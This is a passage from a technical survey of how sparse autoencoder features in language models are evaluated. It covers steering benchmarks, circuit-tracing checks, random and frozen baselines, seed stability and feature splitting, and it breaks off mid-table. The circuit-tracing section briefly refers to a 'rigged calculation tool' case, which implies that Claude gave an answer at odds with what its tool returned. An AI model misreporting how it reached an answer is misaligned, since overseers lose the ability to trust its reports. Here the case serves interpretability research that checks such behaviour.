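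The first latent would fail a test of steering towards its label, but later layers evidently respond to it, because the model continues as though it had read "primary". A low output score therefore means that a latent doesn't directly promote its associated tokens, as one would expect of a latent that supplies information for later processing, and the network may still use it.

### Steering compared with simpler methods

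*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, drawn from existing automated labels for SAE latents. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. *AxBench* also measured how well most of the methods detected the concept in text.

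| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference-in-means method takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. This method, one of the simplest available, beat SAE latents at both detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE latents raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. These results are good evidence that how well a direction tracks a concept is a poor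 predictor of what adding that direction will do. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automated labels. Arad and colleagues tested a different explanation, that most of the latents were the wrong kind for steering. When they kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.1, the steering scores for the two layers of the larger model were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. Much of this roughly threefold improvement didn't come from the filter, since the scores were already 0.293 and 0.387 when they reran the benchmark without it. The filter also removes concepts whose latents steer badly, while the other methods' averages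 include every concept.

The SAE results improved again in May 2026. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept up to 50 of the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several of the site's forums, SAE steering was about as good as the LoRA result from AxBench, though still worse than prompting. They too selected concepts for which a good latent existed, so this doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards any given concept. But the latents' effects usually fitted their labels, and this was still largely true when latents were selected without the output score. So for common topics, a carefully matched label can be a useful guide to the effect of turning up a latent.

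### Why successful steering is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that if turning up a latent produces the concept in its label, the latent must be a unit of the network's own computation. But many directions can produce the same output. Suppose later layers read a concept along a direction $u$, with a normal maximum strength of 1. An SAE has a latent with the same normal maximum, but its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with $u$. If researchers hold the latent at ten times its maximum, they add

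$$10 \times 0.2 = 2$$

units along $u$, twice as much as the network ever has there naturally. The output would probably show the concept, and the label would seem correct, even though the latent points mostly elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues used the same multiple, ten times the maximum, for the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

A random direction of the same size is a useful control, but it wouldn't expose this mistake. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with $u$, so it would add only about 0.2 units. Beating this control shows that the latent points at least partly in a relevant direction, but it doesn't show that the network uses the latent as a unit. The difference-in-means method illustrates the same problem. Its direction is the difference between two averages, and it steers better than most SAE latents, but we wouldn't conclude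 from this that it must be one of the network's basic units.

Strong steering also takes the network outside its normal range. Huang and colleagues point out that most possible interventions give activations values that no input would produce. In the AxBench experiments, stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled" damage. The RAVEL test stays closer to the normal range because it takes each value from a real input, although replacing Paris's country with Tokyo's can still create a combination that the network has never processed.

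Using a direction to induce a behaviour also doesn't show that removing that direction would stop it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the two effects may differ and have to be tested separately.

Steering can also fail for a latent that the network uses. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. If a latent had one fixed effect, these changes would all point in roughly the same direction. Only 25 of the 10,632 latents with enough data in the country test, counted over the three SAE designs, met their criterion for this. In the four prompt-based tasks, 3 of 239 did. A latent that helps the model copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. It can be essential to copying without having any constant effect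 on the output, so no single steering result would describe its role.

### Perturbation checks in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tests a more detailed claim about which features affect which others on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, builds a "replacement model" by substituting a more interpretable network, called a cross-layer transcoder, for parts of each layer. Like an SAE, the transcoder uses sparse features, but it is trained to imitate the computation it replaces rather than to reconstruct an activation. Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which here also shows how the features influence one another.

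The graph describes the replacement model, so it may include steps that the original model doesn't take. To check the graph, researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as predicted. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, lets users set features to any value. Its graphs have "error nodes", which represent the part of the computation that the features don't capture. In the earlier case of the rigged calculation tool, researchers could switch off the features for "ends in 91" and see whether Claude then reported the tool's answer of 492.

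This can be a more demanding test than steering towards a label, because the graph predicts a chain of effects and any link could be wrong. But the researcher still has to choose how to change the feature and by how much. The forum post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments on circuits often vary. It also retests two well-known circuits with a more precise method and finds both much less faithful to the model than the original reports suggested.

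Random controls help here as well. Mueller and colleagues measured how far a circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, with 0 as a perfect match. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, while circuits found by one of the best search methods scored between 0.00 and 0.22. These circuits consist of the model's own components rather than extracted features, but the same comparison would be useful for a feature circuit. If random sets of equally active features reproduced the model's behaviour just as well, the circuit would explain very little.

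## Do these tests tell learned features from random ones?

Researchers can also randomise the network or the autoencoder and see whether the usual scores fall. Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained autoencoders on it as usual, which tests whether the network's training produced the features. Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained network and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, which tests whether the autoencoder's training found the features.

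### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several layers of each model, then did the same for four altered versions:

- *Re-randomised, including embeddings:* they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the weights in that part of the trained network. This included the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network.
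- *Re-randomised, excluding embeddings:* they randomised the other weights in the same way but kept the trained vectors for tokens.
- *Step 0:* they used the model's actual starting weights, from before any training.
- *Noise control:* they kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred, so the network could not recognise even a repeated word.

The noise control shows whether the scores can fall at all. If descriptions scored well even there, the test would be worthless.

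The researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE, mainly with fuzzing, in which a judge uses a latent's description to decide whether marked tokens activate it. In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. Detection scores and standard measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for the two versions. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern in the two model sizes they retested.

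The overlap was weaker in small models, where randomised networks scored relatively low. On several measures, the re-randomised networks resembled the trained one more than the step-0 network did, perhaps because re-randomising preserves the overall size of the weights. A researcher who compared the trained network only with the step-0 network could therefore mistake an effect of weight size for an effect of learning.

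Another result suggests that description scores are insensitive to the quality of the SAE. For the one-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained much smaller SAEs, with only twice as many latents as the layer has neurons and four active at a time. Their reconstruction was clearly worse, but their descriptions scored about as well as those of the larger SAEs.

A random network can produce describable latents because it doesn't destroy the structure of its input. Suppose the vector for a piece of text is a sparse mixture, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A random layer that multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$ gives

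$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same, so an SAE may still find $z$. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed standard word vectors through a small random network with such a step, the output was easier to reconstruct sparsely than the input, so random networks may add to the apparent structure. They do not determine which effect explains their main result.

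### Latents that respond to single tokens

The latents from random networks look different when you read their examples. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one latent was active on the word "trainers" in text about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In a fully randomised version, another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model generated the description "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something" for the second latent, which is a poor fit because the latent seems to respond to one token.

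Heap and colleagues measured this with token entropy. They took the examples that activated a latent most strongly and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activity that fell on each distinct token $t$. Up to scaling, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

It is zero if all the activity falls on one token, and it rises as the activity spreads over more tokens.

In trained models, average token entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more than the current word. In randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Token entropy therefore distinguished trained models from randomised ones, which the description scores could not do.

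But the noise control also had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Its latents were active on many different tokens for no consistent reason. The trained model differed in that some of its latents had both high entropy and good descriptions. One latent in layer 20 was active on the beginnings of surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman, with an entropy of 0.64 and a fuzzing score of 0.90. Four published examples from the noise control had similar entropies, between 0.56 and 0.61, but fuzzing scores of only 0.46 to 0.57. In the randomised networks, latents with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions.

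Heap and colleagues accept that entropy does not measure abstractness directly. The latent that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical writing would have an entropy of zero, so anyone relying on entropy would wrongly group it with the "trainers" latent, even though no one could predict its activity from the token alone. A more direct measure would be how well the current token predicts a latent's activity. A low value would be evidence of learning only if some description predicted the activity better.

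### Tests that trained networks pass

Some comparisons do find a difference between trained and random networks. As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. This fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from trained networks considerably better than from random ones. In language, a single word often reveals a concept, but a chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a network that merely passes on its input has not computed it.

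Proteins give an even clearer example. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small protein model whose tokens are amino acids. They compared the latents with 433 biological concepts from a protein database, such as binding sites and structural motifs, and counted a latent as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. In the trained model, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, covering up to 143 concepts. When they shuffled the model's weights, no latents matched a concept, but hundreds were still strongly associated with single amino acids.

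The same pattern appeared in Pythia. A random network preserves the identity of each token, so it does well on any test that requires only token identity. If Simon and Zou had tested only for amino acids, the shuffled model would have seemed to have many meaningful features. Their biological concepts depend on a longer stretch of the protein, so they are a much better test of what the network has learned.

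Even a tie on a well-chosen concept doesn't prove that the network failed to learn it. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks that learn to solve physical equations. They compared each trained network with five untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. A trained network passed on a concept if its best latent matched the concept more closely than the best latents of 95% of these comparison networks. Trained networks passed on 13 of 25 concepts. They failed on all three concepts for the heat equation, although they solved that equation with an error of only 0.1%. The solution is a smooth curve, and almost any network contains something that resembles it.

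The individual terms of an equation were a harder target. Patil and colleagues wrote down their predictions before training networks on three further equations, and the trained networks' latents beat the comparison networks on all six terms. For the diffusion term in one of these equations, the correlation was 0.68, against a threshold of 0.52. Beating the comparison networks shows that training changed the representation, but not that the new representation is correct. Networks that almost completely failed to solve one equation for a fast-moving wave still beat the comparison networks on all four of its concepts.

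### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the autoencoder needs to learn its latents. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents in each dictionary.

In the *Frozen Decoder*, every decoder vector keeps its random starting direction, and training adjusts only the rest of the SAE. In the *Frozen Encoder*, the encoder stays random, so each latent responds to an arbitrary direction, but training still adjusts the decoder. In the *Soft-Frozen Decoder*, the decoder vectors can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

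The paper reports four close comparisons between a baseline and a fully trained SAE, the last three of them in its abstract:

- explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85
- description scores were 0.87 against 0.90
- sparse probing was 0.69 against 0.72
- causal editing, measured with RAVEL, was 0.73 against 0.72.

The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder baseline, and the other figures come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline. The next table shows each baseline's scores on the measures for one SAE design in layer 12, with about 160 latents active at a time.

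| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline equals the trained SAE on every measure. Of the baselines, the Soft-Frozen Decoder does best on reconstruction and editing, but it falls well behind on probing with five latents. The fully frozen versions reconstruct much less and do worse at editing. The Frozen Encoder also produces far fewer latents with good descriptions, and only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7.

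The Frozen Decoder's random directions still depended partly on the data, because they were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. This made directions in which activations vary widely more likely to be drawn. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, the probing score fell from 0.69 to 0.67 and the explained variance from 0.57 to 0.43.

Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing test, so the trained SAE is 0.22 above guessing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder is 0.16 above. On the editing test, making no edit scores about 0.50. In a later layer of Gemma and in a Llama model, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on this test, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. These similar scores are weak evidence that random directions edit as well as trained ones, because neither did much better than making no edit.

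Korznikov and colleagues ran each version three times. The trained SAEs scored higher by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs per version, a test could easily miss a modest difference, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions perform equally. The frozen baselines come close on some measures, but the claim that they match trained SAEs in general is too strong.

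### How random is the best baseline?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder produces the most striking results, so it matters how much learning its constraint prevents. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that an SAE did most of its learning early. After 5% of training, its explained variance was 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions. The researchers suspected that SAEs work by making small adjustments to a large random dictionary rather than by discovering features.

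They also calculated the chance that at least one random start lies close enough to a given feature direction for its decoder vector to reach that direction exactly. With 73,728 starts in 2,304 dimensions, the chance is below $10^{-315}$, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder can't contain exact copies of arbitrary features. But a decoder vector can be useful without being an exact copy.

A simple calculation that the paper doesn't include shows how much room is left. Let $s$ be a decoder vector's random start and $t$ a target feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows the vector

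$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,t$$

Its length is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1$, and its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the start and 0.6 with the target. A vector that began with no similarity to the feature can therefore reach 0.6 without breaking the rule, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restricted baseline's final directions may therefore be far from random with respect to the features.

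Several latents together can do better. Suppose ten latents start at right angles to one another and to the target, and each moves towards it as far as the rule allows. If all ten are equally active, their sum has length 6 along the target and $0.8\sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$ across it, so its similarity to the target is

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2 + 0.64 \times 10}} \approx 0.92$$

This could help explain why the baseline does well on reconstruction and editing, which can combine many latents, but less well when a probe is limited to one or five. The calculation shows only what the constraint permits, so it doesn't establish how the vectors changed during training. Researchers could test this by subtracting each vector's initial value from its trained value and checking whether the difference points towards a feature that fully trained SAEs also find.

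Tighter limits provide some evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' interpretation. At a limit of 0.95, the largest similarity a direction can have to a target at right angles to its starting point falls from 0.6 to $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing score was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. Directions can evidently score well on these tests while being far from exact. But 0.31 is about 15 times the typical similarity of random directions, so this version isn't fully random.

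Description and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder still let training adjust the encoder freely, so they are poor baselines for testing a claim about what activates a latent. The Frozen Encoder is a better baseline, and it scored lower on both tests.

The Soft-Frozen results show that standard tests can't reliably distinguish accurate decoder directions from rough ones, but not that random directions do as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The abstract in the listing for ICML, the conference that accepted the paper, similarly concludes that current metrics can't certify meaningful features. Another version of the abstract goes further, saying that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's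 mechanisms. The frozen baselines alone support only the narrower conclusion about metrics. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks.

### Which null model suits which claim

Testing one claim properly often takes more than one null model.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The data and the network's design | Whether the network's training mattered |
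| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the network learned about single tokens | Whether the later layers added anything |
| Network trained on another task | General effects of training | Whether the feature is specific to this task |
| Random encoder or decoder | The trained network | Whether the SAE's training found better latents or directions |
| Shuffled labels | The network, the SAE and how common each label is | Whether a match is closer than a search through many latents would find by luck |
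| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Whether individual neurons are special |

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test in which probes on BERT predicted whether film reviews were favourable. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. Words such as "awful" reveal much of the answer, and a randomised network's activations still carry information about them. Guessing is therefore the right baseline for testing whether an activation contains the information, but not whether training put it there.

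A finer comparison keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes only the layers. The same paper used the activations of a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better in the final layers. Those layers did learn something about geography, but comparing them only with guessing would overstate how much, because the result would include everything already in the embeddings.

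Shuffling labels is a suitable test of whether a latent matches a concept, provided that the examples are independent. Neighbouring points in the physics networks are not independent, because they have similar values. Shuffling a concept across points destroys this smoothness, and Patil and colleagues found that every concept then passed easily. Text has a similar problem, because tokens from one document tend to share a topic. Shuffling topic labels between whole documents would be a fairer test than shuffling them between tokens.

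The number of random copies matters as well. The paper on dead salmons gives the probability of a score at least this high, if training made no difference, as

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random copies}}$$

With 100 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. Heap and colleagues used five random seeds to estimate uncertainty for their smallest model. With five copies, the minimum is 1 in 6, so this test can show that trained and random scores overlap but can't establish a difference at the usual 5% threshold.

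A tie in scores is informative only if the test can detect real differences. Chanin found that even the better SAEBench measures were noisier and less able to distinguish SAEs than researchers had assumed. A convincing null comparison therefore needs a case that should score high, such as artificial data with known features, as well as one that should score low, such as Heap and colleagues' noise control.

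These random networks can't show whether a trained network *uses* a feature, because a network with random weights predicts text so badly that there is no competent behaviour to disrupt by switching a latent off. The control for that claim has to be a different change to the same trained network, like the matched ablations of Hoang and colleagues.

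## Do repeated training runs find the same features?

Another way to test a dictionary is to retrain the autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If a latent doesn't appear in the new dictionary, it depended partly on the seed, which weakens any claim that it is a unit of the network itself.

### How to match two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run has no special connection with latent 12 in the next. Researchers usually pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors:

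$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

*Nearest-neighbour matching* pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, even if another latent already has the same partner. *One-to-one matching* uses each latent only once and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Under either method, researchers commonly count a pair as the same feature if its similarity is at least 0.7.

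Suppose two dictionaries, A and B, have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. The average similarity is 0.87, and all three latents in A have a match. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once, so it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. The average falls to 0.67, and only two pairs pass the threshold. Dictionary A has two latents for roughly what B covers with one, and it has nothing like B2, but the nearest-neighbour results show neither difference.

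Real dictionaries seem to contain few such cases. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods' sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

The threshold is more questionable, because two decoder vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. In the earlier three-neuron example, the latent for tennis had the decoder vector (1, 0, 0) and the merged latent for tennis finals had (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). Their similarity is 0.8, so the usual rule would count them as the same feature.

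Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether such matches could arise by chance. They rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps all the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair then reached 0.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for their matches. The matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had almost no correlation. Chance similarities are higher in layers with fewer dimensions, so Patil and colleagues compared their matched physics dictionaries with pairs of random ones.

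### How many features come back?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

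Even with nine runs using different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would have no match. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The latent matched to it in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but another run may not find a latent even if its description is good. Any single dictionary probably lacks some features that people would find meaningful.

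Paulo and Belrose warn that reusing a seed can inflate agreement. Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains why another team could match features between neighbouring layers. Suppose two decoder vectors start out identical, and each still has a similarity of 0.85 to that starting direction after training. If they moved in unrelated directions, their similarity to each other would be about $0.85^2 = 0.72$, which would count as a match even though it came only from their shared starting point.

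Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs from different seeds on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one dictionary, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries that contain a match}}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. About half the features were stable (a rate of at least 0.95), and 8–10% were unstable (a rate of at most 0.05).

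Switching off random sets of stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than switching off random sets of unstable features four times as large. The researchers used larger sets of unstable features because these are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), but the four-to-one ratio only roughly equalises the amount of activity removed. Some of the difference also follows from training, which rewards every run for finding whatever reduces reconstruction error most. Still, someone who wants to explain most of what a dictionary captures can evidently concentrate on the features that recur.

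The descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4% and 32%. A typical unstable feature responded to "wr" at the start of words, and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar expressions. GPT-5 distinguished the groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

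Researchers may be able to identify stable features without training many dictionaries. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would recur in Pythia-70M, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder vector lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be more stable. The predictor still has to learn from examples that come from several runs on at least one network.

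### Different axes for the same space

When a feature doesn't recur, the second dictionary may still represent the same information with different vectors. Suppose one dictionary has latents along the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, 1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-2, 1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(1, -2, 2)$$

No vector in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any vector in the other, so none match under the usual rule. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, meaning that weighted sums of the vectors in either set can produce every point in it if negative weights are allowed.

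Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 that unstable features, which do not recur individually across seeds, still lie in the same subspace. They calculated the main directions of variation among the unstable decoder vectors from one seed and used them to approximate the unstable vectors from another. The approximation was nearly as good as one using the second seed's own main directions.

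A test on synthetic data showed that this mechanism can cause instability. The researchers built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run. The 20 in the plane had an average reappearance rate of about 0.25, although the plane itself was partly reproducible.

The evidence from the real network is weaker than the word "subspace" may suggest, because the unstable vectors effectively occupied about 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions (roughly 450 to 500), compared with about 80% for stable ones. Agreement on a region that large is much less specific than agreement on a plane. The researchers also accept that other mechanisms may produce some unstable features.

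Unstable features are still more than noise. The team pooled features from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. During that training, some of its features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction. An unstable feature is therefore a sign that the network represents something in that region of activation space, but there is less reason to treat its exact direction as one of the network's own units.

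### Feature splitting and the search for canonical units

Dictionary size also affects which features are found. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a small dictionary and three in a larger one: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. This feature splitting raises the question of which dictionary has the right features.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set of units. They define a canonical set as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

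A method called stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by moving latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. A latent that reduces the reconstruction error adds information the small dictionary lacked, while one that increases the error duplicates something already there. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the small dictionary tended to reduce the error. In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one fell below that threshold. One responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had similarities of about 0.3. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and its latents were not just coarser versions of those in the larger one.

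The argument against atomicity is that training rewards merged latents, as in the tennis finals example. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have a latent for every combination, so it needs only one active latent. "Blue square" then looks like a basic feature even if the network represents blue and square separately.

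Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each vector. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

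These results are good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries share components, but they don't show that the "Einstein" latent is only a mixture. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so its parts aren't necessarily atomic either. The study covered two language models and didn't test very large dictionaries.

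### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue in their October 2026 paper that atomic features may exist after all. Their uniqueness theorem assumes that:

- every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ directions, in amounts that are never negative
- no mixture of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out
- the inputs include every combination of $K$ features, in amounts that vary freely.

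Under these assumptions, any other dictionary whose directions meet the same condition needs at least $K$ features for some inputs to describe every activation exactly. If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it needs at least $2K$ features for some inputs. If it has exactly $M$ directions and uses at most $K$ features per input, it must be the same dictionary in a different order.

The blue-square example, in which nine latents describe each shape with one feature instead of two, doesn't contradict this because it breaks the third assumption. If the amount of blue could vary independently of the amount of square, a single "blue square" direction would fit only one ratio between them. The theorem is only as relevant to real networks as that assumption is, and real text certainly doesn't contain every combination of concepts. The theorem also doesn't rule out different dictionaries with more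 than $M$ directions.

A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold everything. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is present, numbered from the most common to the rarest, a good dictionary with $m$ latents will recover feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C \,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M)$$

for some constant $C$ that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. As the dictionary grows, the sum on the right shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer features. This fits the earlier artificial tests, in which SAEs mostly recovered common features. The theorem requires the right number of active latents and assumes that no feature is almost always accompanied by any particular other one. The guarantee also grows slowly. If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, making the dictionary four times as large only doubles the number of features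 it is sure to recover.

Under this theory, larger dictionaries should add features while keeping most of the old ones. Peng and colleagues tested this prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and matched their directions one-to-one, using the 0.7 threshold. In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Google's embedding model and 69.4% for Nvidia's had a match in every larger dictionary.

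They also compared SAE dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, which shared 26–59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the median share was 1% and the maximum was 15%. Some of the collections overlapped, which may explain some of the higher SAE figures, but similar data clearly isn't enough to make every method agree.

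The theory also predicts that a general feature that splits as the dictionary grows will return when the dictionary is large enough. Suppose the concepts are "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has one latent, the best choice is roughly "pet". If it has two, "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" are better, and no latent is active for all pets. If it has three, it can have a separate latent for each concept. In the Google embeddings, the best latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% in one with 2,048 latents and 95% in the largest.

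The temporary loss disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could have as many active latents as the largest ones. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore be a major cause of splitting, and preventing it may not always require a larger dictionary.

The two teams agree that small dictionaries are incomplete, since the recovery principle also implies that they miss features. The teams disagree about whether larger dictionaries keep producing new combinations or eventually settle on fixed parts. The persistence results support fixed parts for many features, but not for whole dictionaries. At 32,768 latents, only 49% of directions in the Google model and 39% in the Nvidia model had a match in both larger dictionaries. The tests also used embeddings of whole texts, so they don't show which view is right for the layers inside language models that Leask and colleagues studied.

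### Why the figures differ so much

The published shares range from under 2% to more than 90%:

| Study | Network and number of latents | What counts as agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder both match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | The same | 42% |
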